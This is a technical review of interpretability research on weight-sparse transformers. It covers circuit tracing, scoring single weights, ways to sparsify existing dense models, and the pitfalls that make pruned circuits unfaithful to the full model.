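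Gao and colleagues tested for both kinds of failure in the full model, not just the circuit. Long nested lists made the model predict a single bracket, and its performance worsened as the value in the channel that holds the average fell. A misleading comment also made it close a flat list with two brackets. This is some of the best evidence in their paper, because the explanation predicted mistakes on inputs they had not used to find the circuit.

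Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake on long lists. They may also count by averaging, but other ways of counting brackets might fail on long lists too, and Gao and colleagues didn't trace the mechanism in the dense models. The researchers have some more general evidence that sparse and dense models behave alike. The tokens that a sparse model predicts poorly are largely the ones that a dense model predicts poorly, and the correlation is about as strong as between two dense models with different starting weights.

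Gao and colleagues explain bracket counting less completely than quotation marks. They left out another attention layer, which strengthens the average, and scaled up the first head's output to compensate. To justify this, they replaced the extra layer's contribution with a simple function of the first head's output. This raised the loss on ordinary code by 0.0007 nats per token, while removing the contribution altogether raised it by 0.004, so the function accounts for most but not all of what the layer adds. The six channels in the final description have 283 edges to the rest of the model, and parts that Gao and colleagues left out have another 1,217. They doubt that anyone could trace this circuit without examples of the task.

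They only partly explained their third circuit, which tracks whether a variable called `current` is a set or a string. One attention head copies the variable's name to the place where the code defines its type. When the name appears again, a later head finds the matching copy and retrieves the type. The channels involved have 100 edges.

### Explaining one weight at a time

A circuit explains what some weights do in one task, but the same weights may do other things elsewhere. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) therefore examines single weights across ordinary text and tests whether a short description of each weight can predict where it matters.

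They set the weight to zero and record where the model's predictions change most. A language model reads these passages and writes up to 100 candidate descriptions in the form of short Python functions, such as one that returns true if the current token is "import" or "from". To score a description, they run the model with the weight removed everywhere except where the description applies. If *L*₀ is the normal loss, *L*₋ the loss without the weight, and *L*ᶠ the loss with the weight restored only where the description applies, then

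recovery = 1 − (*L*ᶠ − *L*₀) / (*L*₋ − *L*₀)

Recovery is 1 if restoring the weight only where the description applies undoes all the damage. The inverse score uses the same formula, but with the weight restored only where the description does not apply. A good description has high recovery and a low inverse score. The overall score is the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse.

Suppose removing a weight raises the loss from 2.3400 to 2.3410. Restoring the weight where the description applies lowers the loss to 2.3401, and restoring it everywhere else lowers the loss only to 2.3408. Recovery is then 0.9 and the inverse is 0.2, so the score is 0.8. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim count a weight as interpretable if its best description scores at least 0.75.

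| Description | Recovery | Inverse | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one above | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| A random half of all tokens | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Every token | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A description that applies to every token gets a perfect score but is uninformative, so descriptions that apply to more than half of the tokens are rejected.

With so many candidates, some descriptions will fit the sample text by luck, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested each winner on one new sample of text, and then more strictly on ten others. A weight counts as robust if its average score on the ten samples is at least 0.75 and clearly above what noise could produce. They tested weights from the MLP layers of four models: a sparse model from Gao and colleagues, with about 99% of its weights at zero; two models that Drori trained on simple stories, one sparse and one dense; and Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense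 model trained on general text.

| Model | Original sample | One new sample | Robust on ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The workshop version, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives higher figures of 17% to 35% for sparse models and 5% to 9% for dense ones. These match the results of the test on a single new sample. The abstract of the full paper gives 12% to 31% for sparse models, a range that doesn't match any column of its results.

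The comparison between Drori's two models is the fairest, because they share an architecture and a dataset. On one new sample, the sparse model has about twice the dense model's rate of interpretable weights, and on the robust test it has about six times the rate. Part of this difference is probably because a single weight does so little in a dense model. Many dense weights have effects close to the smallest the test can measure, so their scores vary a lot from sample to sample. When Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim separated real differences between weights from this noise, the real differences made up 85% to 90% of the variation in the sparse models, but only 47% in Pythia-70m. The dense models might still have understandable parts made up of many weights.

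The descriptions can show detail that isn't visible at the level of neurons. One neuron in the model from Gao and colleagues seems to detect numbers. It has nine nonzero input weights, and which of them matter depends on whether the number has one, two or three digits. In Drori's sparse model, a neuron that responds to verbs such as "whispered" has some weights that activate it on these verbs and others that suppress it on verbs such as "thought".

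The rates also depend on what the descriptions may refer to. One weight in the quotation mark circuit scored −0.98 when a description could use only the current token, and 0.83 when it could also use the eight tokens before it. Most of the successful descriptions concern a single token or its neighbour. A weight that responds to something more abstract, such as whether a passage refers to a person, would probably fail, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim consider their rates a lower bound. Changing the language model that writes the descriptions also changed the rates by up to 30 percentage points, but the ranking of the four models stayed the same.

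Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim count zero weights as explained when they conclude that most parameters in sparse models have an explanation. In a model with 99% of its weights at zero, that conclusion would hold even if nobody could explain any of the nonzero weights. Out of 10,000 weights in such a model, about 100 are nonzero, and about 15 of those pass the robust test. Even for those 15, the description covers when the weight matters but not what it contributes.

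### Why the models are expensive and small

Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. Setting a weight to zero should save a multiplication, but graphics processors are built to multiply large, solid blocks of numbers. On an H100, the hardware for such blocks performs about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. The faster hardware can't efficiently multiply matrices whose nonzero weights are scattered irregularly.

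Training also takes extra compute and memory. The model starts out dense, and the optimizer needs a gradient for every weight, even those at zero, because any of them might become nonzero again. It also stores running averages of these gradients for every weight. Gao and colleagues wrote faster software for sparse matrices but couldn't easily use it in training, and chose to spend their time on other experiments. Many neurons also become inactive during training, which wastes some of the computation.

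Better software could reduce the gap but, they argue, not close it. Moving scattered numbers to the right place on a chip takes extra wiring, so even a processor built for sparse models couldn't do as many calculations as one built for dense models.

In a forum post, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao says he still thinks the method is worthwhile because it guarantees that few units interact and that the model has no interference weights. Interference weights exist only because features overlap, and serve no purpose of their own. He says this guarantee comes at "a terrible cost".

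Besides the expense of larger models, Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. By comparison, GPT-2 XL, a dense model from 2019, has 1.5 billion weights. In the more complex tasks, concepts still spread over several nodes, and those nodes also serve other functions, though less than in dense models. Gao and colleagues suggest that much wider models might fix this, but also that a little superposition may be useful to a network.

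All 20 tasks also depend on simple rules of Python. When Gao and colleagues announced their results on a forum, Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development, asked how the method could scale to something like a model's high-level goals, which must involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels. Gao and colleagues don't give a firm answer in their paper. They suggest using other AI systems to make sense of large circuits, and accept that more capable models may do some things in ways that have no simple description.

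### Larger and cheaper models since early 2026

Later work has produced larger sparse models, but with much looser limits on the share of nonzero weights. Sheng and Fu used the same rule of keeping the largest weights in models with about 416 million weights, and set between 25% and 90% of them to zero. In the sparsest of these models, one weight in ten was nonzero, 100 times the share in the sparsest models from Gao and colleagues, so tracing the connections by hand would be much harder.

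Software has also improved. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) introduces programs for NVIDIA processors that speed up training and use when nonzero activations are scattered irregularly, but they don't solve the problem of scattered weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, still lists the amount of computation and the difficulty of going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights as unsolved problems.

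Gao and colleagues hope to build a series of sparse models with abilities up to those of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and to look for patterns in their circuits that also occur in larger dense models. They don't expect anyone to train a frontier model this way. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) cites the extra computation needed to train sparse models as a reason to start from a dense model's weights instead.

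## Making an existing dense model sparser

The models people most want to understand are dense and already trained. Training an equally capable sparse model takes far more computation, and its circuits might not match those of the dense model. Researchers have therefore tried four ways of getting a sparse version of a trained dense model: removing most of its attention connections, training a sparse model alongside it, splitting its weight matrices into sparse factors, and rewriting its weights as a sum of simple parts. The results are generally easier to trace than the original, but it is hard to show that they work the same way.

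### Removing attention connections

In an ordinary attention head, each token gives every earlier token some attention, because softmax never produces an exact zero. Anyone tracing where a piece of information came from has to consider all these connections. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) added a gate to each connection in already trained models, then trained the models further to close as many gates as possible.

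Each gate opens at random, letting token *i* attend to token *j* with probability sigmoid(*q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ), where *q*ᵢ is token *i*'s query and *k*ⱼ is token *j*'s key. The gate opens 88% of the time if the dot product is 2, and 0.25% of the time if it is −6. A closed gate sets the attention to exactly zero. Nothing else in the calculation changes, so training can start from the original weights.

The training loss is

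expected number of open gates + λ × (prediction loss − τ)

where τ is the prediction loss that the researchers are willing to accept. While the loss is below τ, λ falls and training concentrates on closing gates. When the loss rises above τ, λ grows and training concentrates on prediction. Users therefore choose how much accuracy to give up, which is easier to judge than a penalty strength such as β. Draye and colleagues also added a KL penalty that keeps the model's outputs close to the original's.

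| Model | Text length in training | Original loss | Target loss (τ) | Connections kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 64 tokens | 3.48 | 3.50 | 0.22% |
| OLMo, 7 billion parameters | 512 tokens | 2.25 | 2.29 | 0.44% |

Both models ended within 0.01 of the target, so they lost very little accuracy. In a 64-token text, each head has 2,080 possible connections from a token to itself or an earlier token, and 0.22% of those is about five.

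To find circuits, Draye and colleagues ranked attention heads, and then individual connections, by how much the answer changed when they replaced each one's activation with its value on an altered prompt. They counted how many of the top-ranked heads or connections were needed to recover 90% of the model's preference for the right answer. When GPT-2 had to continue a repeated string of letters, the original model needed 61 heads and the sparse version needed 9. Across all tasks and both models, the sparse versions needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections.

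The reduction in heads is better evidence that the model's organisation changed than the reduction in connections. The sparse GPT-2 has about 450 times fewer open connections throughout, so its circuits would contain far fewer connections even if the model were organised as before. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, found this effect in pruned vision transformers, whose circuits contained far fewer weights but no fewer nodes. Zhang also fine-tuned a dense model without pruning it, and most of the interpretability measures changed about as much as they did with pruning. Draye and colleagues compared their sparse models with the original models, which had no extra training, so some of the improvement could come from the extra training alone.

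Sparse attention also helps people trace how a feature at one token influences a feature at another. Draye and colleagues did this for GPT-2 with cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to several later layers. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads carried 80% of the influence from the features for "large" to the prediction "small", compared with more than forty in the original model. Calculating these influences for one prompt took minutes instead of hours because the software can skip closed connections, which have no influence. The MLP layers remain dense, and this method does not make them easier to interpret.

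### A sparse model that runs alongside the dense one

Gao and colleagues leave the dense model unchanged and train a weight-sparse model to match it layer by layer. A "bridge" before each attention and MLP layer translates between the two models' activations. Its encoder maps the dense model's activations linearly to the sparse model's, then keeps only the largest values. Its decoder is a linear map in the other direction.

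Training combines four losses:

1. The sparse model's ordinary loss on predicting text.
2. The translation error at each bridge, in both directions.
3. The KL divergence from the dense model's output when the dense model runs up to some layer and the sparse model finishes the calculation.
4. The same divergence when the sparse model starts and the dense model finishes.

The mixed runs make it harder for the sparse model to compute things differently from the dense model, because each model has to continue from what the other has computed. But a four-layer model has four attention layers and four MLP layers, so there are 2⁸, or 256, ways to divide these layers between the two models. Gao and colleagues train only on runs that switch models once.

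The bridges let a researcher find a meaningful channel in the sparse model and use it to steer the dense one. Suppose a channel is 2 inside a double-quoted string and −2 inside a single-quoted one. Changing the quote type from double to single means adding −4 to the channel. If the bridge maps one unit of this channel to 0.5 on one dense activation and −0.1 on another, the researcher adds −2 to the first and 0.4 to the second. Gao and colleagues also correct for the different sizes of the two models' activations, and can apply all, part or none of the change.

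Gao and colleagues tested this on two channels in four-layer models. One channel recorded the type of quotation mark. When they gave the dense model a double-quoted string and steered this channel towards its value for a single-quoted string, the probability of a single closing quote rose steeply. The other channel was strongly negative on lines starting with `if`, `while` or `except`, which should all end in a colon. They gave the dense model a line ending in `return True`, which should be followed by a new line, and steered the channel towards its value for `while True`. The probability of a colon rose less steeply, which they describe as consistent with a partial edit.

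Both tests show that the translated direction affects the dense model's output in the expected way. They provide much less evidence about how the dense model computes the information stored in that direction. The average difference between the dense model's own activations on single-quoted and double-quoted strings would probably also change the closing quote, and it can be calculated without a sparse model. Gao and colleagues call these results preliminary.

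The dense model loses no performance, since nothing in it changes permanently, but the method requires training an entire sparse model with bridges. To limit the compute needed for a frontier model, Gao and colleagues suggest training the bridged sparse model only on a narrow, important kind of text, such as cases of deception or refusal.

### Splitting a weight matrix into two sparse ones

*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* describes a much cheaper method. It replaces a dense weight matrix *W* with the product of two sparse matrices:

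*W* ≈ *AB*

Each column of *A* and the matching row of *B* form a unit. The unit computes a weighted sum of the inputs where its column is nonzero, then adds a multiple of that sum to each output where its row is nonzero. A unit with ten inputs and ten outputs has 20 weights but contributes to 100 entries of *W*, so two matrices with few nonzero weights can approximate a matrix with many.

The method limits the total number of nonzero weights in *A* and *B*, then minimizes the average squared difference between *hW* and *hAB*, where *h* is an activation vector from sample text. The algorithm works as follows:

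1. Hold *B* fixed and solve for the best *A* by least squares.
2. Keep the largest entries of *A* and set the rest to zero.
3. Repeat these two steps, carrying a correction for the entries removed into the next solution.
4. Do the same for *B* with *A* fixed, and keep alternating between the two.
5. Fix the positions of the zeros and refit the remaining entries of *B*.

Using sample text directs the limited number of weights towards inputs that actually occur. At 75% sparsity, a version that approximates *W* without sample text got closer to the original weights (a relative error of 0.366 instead of 0.415), but the model predicted text worse.

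The researchers tested single MLP matrices in GPT-2 small, in Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, and in Qwen3.5-27B. In GPT-2, a few thousand tokens of sample text were enough for a good match, compared with about a million for transcoders. They then ranked the units by their estimated effect on a task and ran two tests, first setting all but the top units to their average activation, then setting only the top units to theirs. They compared methods on these tests only when the replaced models' text-prediction losses were at most 0.001 apart.

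On GPT-2's four tasks, which included the names task and the greater-than task, the sparse factors needed far fewer edges than transcoders to preserve the same share of the model's performance. The trend was the same in the larger models. Part of this advantage comes from the measure, which counts every nonzero weight attached to a unit, because a unit in an ordinary transcoder can read from and write to every channel. Exact dense factors of the GPT-2 matrix also needed more edges than the sparse factors, but that comparison has the same problem. The matrix has 3,072 inputs and 768 outputs, so a single dense unit has 3,840 edges, and dense factors could need fewer edges overall only if they used very few units.

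The researchers also replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small at once. The small errors in each matrix added up, so they fine-tuned the nonzero weights and left the zeros in place. For comparison, they trained a sparse model from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights, 26.8 million.

| Model | Tokens of text | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse factors | 4.2 million | 3.90 |
| Sparse factors, fine-tuned | 20.6 million | 3.44 |
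| Sparse model trained from scratch | 2,884 million | 3.45 |

This saves a lot of training for anyone who already has GPT-2, although the count leaves out the text OpenAI used to train it. The comparison shows that the factors do as well as another sparse model, but it doesn't measure how much worse they are than the dense GPT-2. On two of the tasks, the two sparse models had circuits of about the same size. On the names task and the documentation task, removing the circuit from the model trained from scratch hardly hurt its performance or even improved it, while the circuits from the fine-tuned factors passed both tests.

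The evidence that people can interpret the units is weaker. The researchers examined six high-ranking units from a greater-than circuit, and four seemed to respond to numbers, quantities or measurements. They also used one unit to edit GPT-2's original weights so that the model favoured "down" over "left" after "The opposite of up is". This edit affected seven unrelated prompts less than an equally strong edit made with a common fine-tuning method did. But an edit based on the model's exact activations for that prompt did even better, so the unit isn't necessarily the one the model uses.

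### Rewriting the weights as a sum of simple parts

A dense model might be made of simple parts that don't line up with its individual weights. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim could explain very few individual weights in dense models, but they expect methods like theirs to become useful for these models once someone finds a better way to divide the weights. Parameter decomposition is an attempt to find one.

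Take the two neurons from the pruning example that compute 0.71A + 0.71B and 0.71A − 0.71B. None of their four weights means much alone, but the weights are the sum of two simple matrices:

| | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Part that reads feature A | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Part that reads feature B | 0.71 | −0.71 |

On an input that contains only A, the model needs only the first part. Both parts have rank one, so each reads one direction in its input and writes one direction in its output. The method tries to keep the number of parts needed on each input small. It doesn't make the weights sparse, because in a real model a part's directions can involve every channel.

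Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, proposed splitting a network's weights into parts that add up to the original weights and are as simple as possible, with as few as possible needed on any given input. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, called this method impractical because it took too much computation and was too sensitive to its settings, and introduced a version that scales better. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, then decomposed a whole small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters.

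This method splits each weight matrix into many rank-one subcomponents, plus a remainder that makes the sum exact. A second network takes the input and gives each subcomponent an importance score *g* between 0 and 1 at every token. The method then multiplies each subcomponent by a number between *g* and 1 and measures the KL divergence between the resulting output and the original. A subcomponent with a score of 1 always stays at full strength, while one with a score of 0 can take any strength from 0 to 1. Training penalizes high scores, frequent use of a subcomponent, a large remainder, and changes in the output when the strengths are chosen randomly or adversarially.

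Bushnaq and colleagues gave the method 38,912 subcomponents, and it used about 10,000 of them. On average, 205 mattered at each token. The full set nearly matched the original model, but removing all except those that mattered at each token made predictions noticeably worse. The last column shows how much of its training the original model needed to reach the same loss.

| Strength of the subcomponents | Loss | Share of original training |
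|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All at full strength, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Each at a random strength between *g* and 1 | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with *g* above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with *g* above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

Even an increase of 0.2 or 0.3 in the loss returns the model to a level it had reached early in its training. An explanation built only from the important subcomponents therefore omits much of what the model learned later.

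To test whether the subcomponents are readable, Bushnaq and colleagues gave a language model several passages on which a subcomponent mattered and one on which it didn't, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Once they ignored scores below 0.1, the subcomponents did about as well as features from standard transcoders. When they doubled or quadrupled the number of available subcomponents, the number in use stayed roughly constant, whereas transcoder features kept splitting into narrower ones. This suggests that the subcomponents reflect something about the model and not just how many were made available.

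The method also works on attention layers, where one behaviour can be spread over several heads. Bushnaq and colleagues found a pair of subcomponents, one in the queries and one in the keys, that made several heads attend to recent tokens. Removing the query subcomponent greatly reduced this attention, while removing others had little effect. Some subcomponents are harder to interpret. One that helped carry the information that a princess is female was active on women's names, but also in other contexts, including scientific ones.

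It isn't yet clear how well this works on larger models. In the forum announcement of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the researchers call the approach "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". But when the sparse factor researchers tried it on one GPT-2 matrix, the result didn't match the original closely enough for their circuit tests, so they used a modified version. The method competes with their own, and they may not have found its best settings. One reply in the forum discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* concedes that the method would have trouble separating several circuits in a layer if the model used all of them on every token.

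### Whether the sparse version works like the original

Two models can give the same answers for different reasons. A dense model that kept a running count of brackets would close short lists as well as the sparse model that averaged them. A researcher who studied the sparse model in place of the dense one, and compared them only on short lists, would explain the dense model incorrectly and wrongly expect it to make mistakes on long lists. How serious this risk is depends on what each method changes.

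| Method | What happens to the dense model | What someone has to train | What a successful result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention | Its weights and attention change | The model itself, for longer | A claim about a closely related model |
| Bridges | It stays the same | A sparse model and the bridges | A claim that certain directions in the dense activations affect the output |
| Sparse factors | Approximate copies replace its matrices | The factors, and fine-tuning if they replace every matrix | A claim about which paths through the copies a task needs |
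| Parameter decomposition | It stays the same, but as a sum of parts | The parts and the network that scores them | A claim about which parts of the original weights an output needs |

Sparse attention offers the least protection against changes in the model's internal computation. Draye and colleagues show that the sparse OLMo keeps most of its performance on standard benchmarks, and their KL penalty keeps its outputs similar to the original's, but neither constrains how the model computes those outputs. They take the tiny number of remaining connections as a sign that much of the original attention was redundant. But they also say that training allows the model to reorganise its connections, so some computation may have moved from attention into the MLP layers. They warn against treating sparse circuits as complete explanations.

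Bridges tie the two models together at every layer, so the sparse model can't easily reach the output through entirely different intermediate steps, but it could still compute the same intermediate values differently within a layer. The evidence that the dense model responds as expected covers only two channels, which Gao and colleagues chose by hand.

When sparse factors replace a single matrix, the rest of the model is unchanged, so the new model has little room to compute its predictions differently from the original. It has more room when they replace every matrix, because fine-tuning optimizes for good predictions rather than closeness to the original matrices. Even when the product of the factors closely matches the original matrix, this doesn't establish which units are real, since many pairs of sparse matrices can have nearly the same product. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient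 Circuit Extraction* acknowledges that the units can depend on the sample text, the starting values and the level of sparsity, and that its circuits are neither unique nor complete.

Parameter decomposition addresses this problem most directly, because its parts add up to the weights that the dense model uses. But an explanation can still include too few of those parts. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the subcomponents that make the model continue "The princess lost" with "her", which the original model does with a probability of 0.586. Six subcomponents were enough to raise this to 0.895. They form a simple explanation, in which one path carries the information that the princess is female and another detects that a pronoun may follow "lost". But when an algorithm set the strengths of the other subcomponents to do as much damage as possible, the probability fell below 0.0005.

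A search that accounted for such damage kept 150 subcomponents, and the probability fell only to 0.443. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the six can produce the answer but don't suppress the paths to other answers, as the full model must. The researchers don't claim to understand all 150.

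## Checking that a small circuit is what the network really uses

Researchers usually test a circuit by removing the rest of the network and checking whether the model still does the task. The six subcomponents behind "The princess lost her" would easily pass this test, although they don't fully explain how the model does the task. A pruning search makes misleading results like this more likely, because it selects for a small set of parts with a low loss, and that set may do the task differently from the full network.

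### Parts that cancel out

Suppose three parts of a network contribute 2, 5 and −5 to the score of the right answer.

| Parts removed | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 2 + 5 − 5 = 2 |
| The 5 and the −5 | 2 |
| Only the 5 | −3 |
| Only the −5 | 7 |

A search that can remove any set of parts will remove the two large ones together, because doing so shrinks the circuit without changing the score. The resulting explanation includes only the part that contributes 2 and omits the two parts with the largest effects.

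This does no harm if the two parts cancel on every input. But suppose the −5 appears only when a sentence mentions two people, as every example of the task does. On a sentence about one person, the full network's score would be 7, while the explanation would still predict 2.

A real network has thousands of parts, so a search has far more ways to find effects that cancel.

### Drori's replication

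Drori trained weight-sparse models on simple stories and searched them for circuits that perform three tasks, using nearly the same mask method as Gao and colleagues. In the first task, the model reads a phrase such as "when Rita went home," and must continue with "she". In the second, it reads a phrase such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" and must choose "him", to match Leo. In the third, it decides whether a sentence ends in a question mark or a full stop.

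The original work's main result mostly held. On both pronoun tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model at the same loss. On the punctuation task, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and by a smaller margin. The circuits also looked readable, but Drori then found four reasons to doubt that they describe the models they came from.

In a nonsense version of the first task, the right continuation was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. A model would not learn this rule from stories. The search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes with a loss below 0.05, which corresponds to a probability of about 95% for the "right" word. The real task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss. The difference is somewhat reassuring, but 30 nodes would still look impressively small to someone who didn't know the task was nonsense.

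In the full model, one head attends strongly from the last word to the name, but this attention pattern is also missing from the circuit for the pronoun task. The circuit includes the head but none of its queries or keys, so the head attends to every token equally. The circuit still works because the values it keeps are large on names and tiny on everything else. Someone who studied only the circuit would wrongly conclude that the model does not attend specifically to the name.

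Some nodes also changed their meaning between the pruned and full models. In the circuit for the two-name task, one node was negative on women's names, while in the full model it was positive on men's names. At the end of the prompt, another node in a circuit for this task recorded the first person's gender, but in the full model its value there didn't depend on the first name. A third node detected questions in the pruned model but not in the full one.

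The last problem appeared on a kind of prompt not used in the search. Drori had searched for a circuit for the two-name task using only prompts in which the two people had opposite genders. On these prompts, a circuit can get the right pronoun either by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. When both people have the same gender, the second rule always gives the wrong pronoun. The full model chose correctly on 89% of opposite-gender prompts and 81% of same-gender ones, so it can't have relied mainly on the second rule.

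Drori ran the search 100 times, varying the starting mask and the order of examples, and 77 runs met the loss target of 0.15. Many of the circuits from those runs gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender prompts. These circuits implemented the wrong rule, which was not detectable from their loss or size.

### Layer normalisation and the choice of zero

Layer normalisation can make it easy for a pruned model to perform well without working the way the full model does. Suppose ten nodes in the full model each add 1 to the residual stream in the direction of the right answer, and all other activity is at right angles to that direction, with a length of 30. The whole vector then has a length of √(10² + 30²) ≈ 31.6. If normalisation divides the vector by its length, the component in the direction of the right answer becomes 10 / 31.6 ≈ 0.32.

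If a circuit keeps only one of the ten nodes and the other activity shrinks to a length of 1, the vector has a length of 1.41, so the right answer gets 0.71. That one node has more than twice the effect that all ten had before. Drori found that the residual stream was indeed smaller in the pruned models just before the final normalisation.

One remedy is to run the full model first, record the number that each normalisation step divides by, and use the same numbers in the pruned model. In the example, the single node would then contribute only 1 / 31.6, or about 0.03. When Drori did this, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss. They did better on same-gender prompts in a model with a residual stream of 3,072 channels, but worse in one with 1,024. Drori had tuned the search once for each model and reused those settings for all 100 runs, so luck in the tuning may explain part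 of the difference.

The circuits also depended on what replaced the removed nodes. Drori used zeros because they usually gave much smaller circuits than averages, but later thought averages might have been more faithful. With averages, even the first pronoun task would have needed about 100 nodes. Choosing the method that gave the smallest circuits seems to have favoured misleading circuits.

As Drori points out, these results are evidence against the pruning method but provide little evidence about sparse training itself. A sparse model may well have simple circuits that this search fails to find. The results also don't show that the circuits of Gao and colleagues are wrong, since those were found in other models, on other tasks, and using average ablation.

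### The evidence for the original circuits

Gao and colleagues have evidence beyond a low loss that the full model uses their circuits. The circuits passed tests of sufficiency and necessity with mean ablation, and removing larger circuits hurt the full model slightly more. The researchers also used a circuit to correctly predict the full model's mistakes in counting brackets, which would have been unlikely to work if the circuit existed only in the pruned model.

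Those predictions cover only one of the three circuits that Gao and colleagues explained in detail. For the other tasks, the evidence comes mostly from average ablation, which they admit is an imperfect measure of faithfulness. They argue that unusual states usually hurt performance, which is probably true of an ablation chosen at random. But the search tries a huge number of ablations and keeps those that give a low loss with few nodes, so it can find the rare ones that help.

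### Masks that create an ability

Work on networks with random weights shows how much a mask can do by itself. In *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019) started with a large image classifier whose weights were random. They gave each weight a score, and the network used only the 30% of weights in each layer with the highest scores. Training changed the scores but not the weights.

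The resulting network classified 73.3% of ImageNet photographs correctly, the same as ResNet-34, an ordinary trained network of about the same size. The large network's outputs would be meaningless with all its random weights, so the ability came entirely from choosing which weights to keep. The method built on earlier work by Zhou and others, whose masked random networks reached 65.4% accuracy on a simpler set of photographs.

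The effect extends beyond images to translation. In *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021) built a translation model by reusing a single layer of random weights under several different masks. On one translation test, it scored 29.45 on BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches human ones. With pretrained word embeddings, it scored 34.14, which is 98% of a small trained transformer's score.

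Not every small circuit works only because of how its mask was chosen. Choosing 30% of 69 million weights takes about 61 million bits, which leaves a lot of room to store what the network needs to know about photographs. But choosing 30 nodes out of 10,000, for example, takes only about 290 bits, far too few to learn ImageNet. However, Drori's first task used ten names, and sorting ten names into two groups takes only 10 bits. A small circuit is therefore weaker evidence of what the network uses when the task is tiny, as most tasks in this research are.

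The nonsense circuit also didn't start from random weights. The sparse model had presumably learned which names belong to men and women, so the mask may only have had to connect that knowledge to the wrong words. Part of such a circuit could be a fair description of the model even though the whole circuit is not.

### Many circuits for one task

If several quite different circuits pass the same test, passing can't show that any one of them is the mechanism. To look for such alternatives, Chen, Jin and colleagues (*All Circuits Lead to Rome*, 2026) found one circuit, then ran the search again with a penalty on every edge in the first circuit. They also required each circuit to work when everything outside it was set to zero.

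On the task about Mary and John, two circuits in GPT-2 small both chose the right name every time. They had 1,158 and 1,289 edges but shared only 96, while two random sets of edges of these sizes would share about 46. Each circuit also seemed necessary, because removing either one reduced the model's accuracy to about 46%, slightly worse than guessing.

Both circuits passed the necessity test, which is strange because removing the first leaves 1,193 of the second's 1,289 edges in place, and the second performs perfectly on its own. Either the 96 shared edges matter a great deal, or the rest of the network interferes when a circuit is removed. In both cases, neither circuit fully accounts for the network's behavior.

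Chen and colleagues go further and argue, on weaker evidence, that a task has no indispensable parts. When they ran 20 searches from different random starts, without the penalty, 20 edges appeared in every circuit. They stress that this is few compared with the 6,560 edges that appeared in at least one circuit. But each circuit contained only about 3% of the network's edges, so 20 random sets of that size would almost certainly have no edge common to all of them.

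Repeating the searches with the penalty produced circuits that all shared 11 edges, and with these edges alone the model predicted the right name more than 90% of the time. Three edges were enough for 86.7% accuracy. They run from the input to the first MLP layer, from there to the values of one late attention head, and from that head to the output. None of them leads to the head's queries or keys, so the circuit can't control which tokens the head reads. It may get the right answer by something like counting, since each sentence contains one name twice and the other once. If so, this is another circuit that works without the attention pattern a proper explanation would need.

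When Chen and colleagues removed these three edges from the circuits they had found earlier, average accuracy fell to 52.3%. They then searched for circuits without the edges, but found none with accuracy above 80% on the full task. They succeeded only when they split the task by the order of the names. This makes the task much easier, because the answer is always the first name in one half and the second name in the other, so a circuit doesn't need to work out which name is repeated.

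Their more general point is well supported. Many different sets of parts can give nearly the same total, just as 6 can be written as 1 + 5, 2 + 4 or 1 + 2 + 3. The number of possible sets also grows extremely fast with the size of the network. Even ACDC, which has no random starting point, gave different circuits when Chen and colleagues changed the order in which it tested the heads within a layer. The circuits had 353 edges on average, and 174 edges appeared in all of them.

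How much the circuits overlap also depends on what the search tries to match. The two least similar circuits that Edge Pruning found for the names task shared only 6% of their combined edges when the search minimized the task loss, and 34% when it matched the full model's output over all possible next words. Chen and colleagues suspect that the second search just keeps edges needed for other words. They may be right, but a circuit that has to match more of the model's behaviour also has fewer different ways to succeed.

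### Measuring the overlap

The measured overlap between two circuits can depend heavily on how ties in the ranking are broken. Sheng and Fu compared the top ten attention heads of a dense model and a 75% sparse one on proofs that both models solved. They measured overlap as the number of heads in both lists divided by the number in at least one. The overlap was 0.666, or about eight shared heads, with a fixed rule for breaking ties, but 0.028, or about half a shared head on average, when ties were broken at random.

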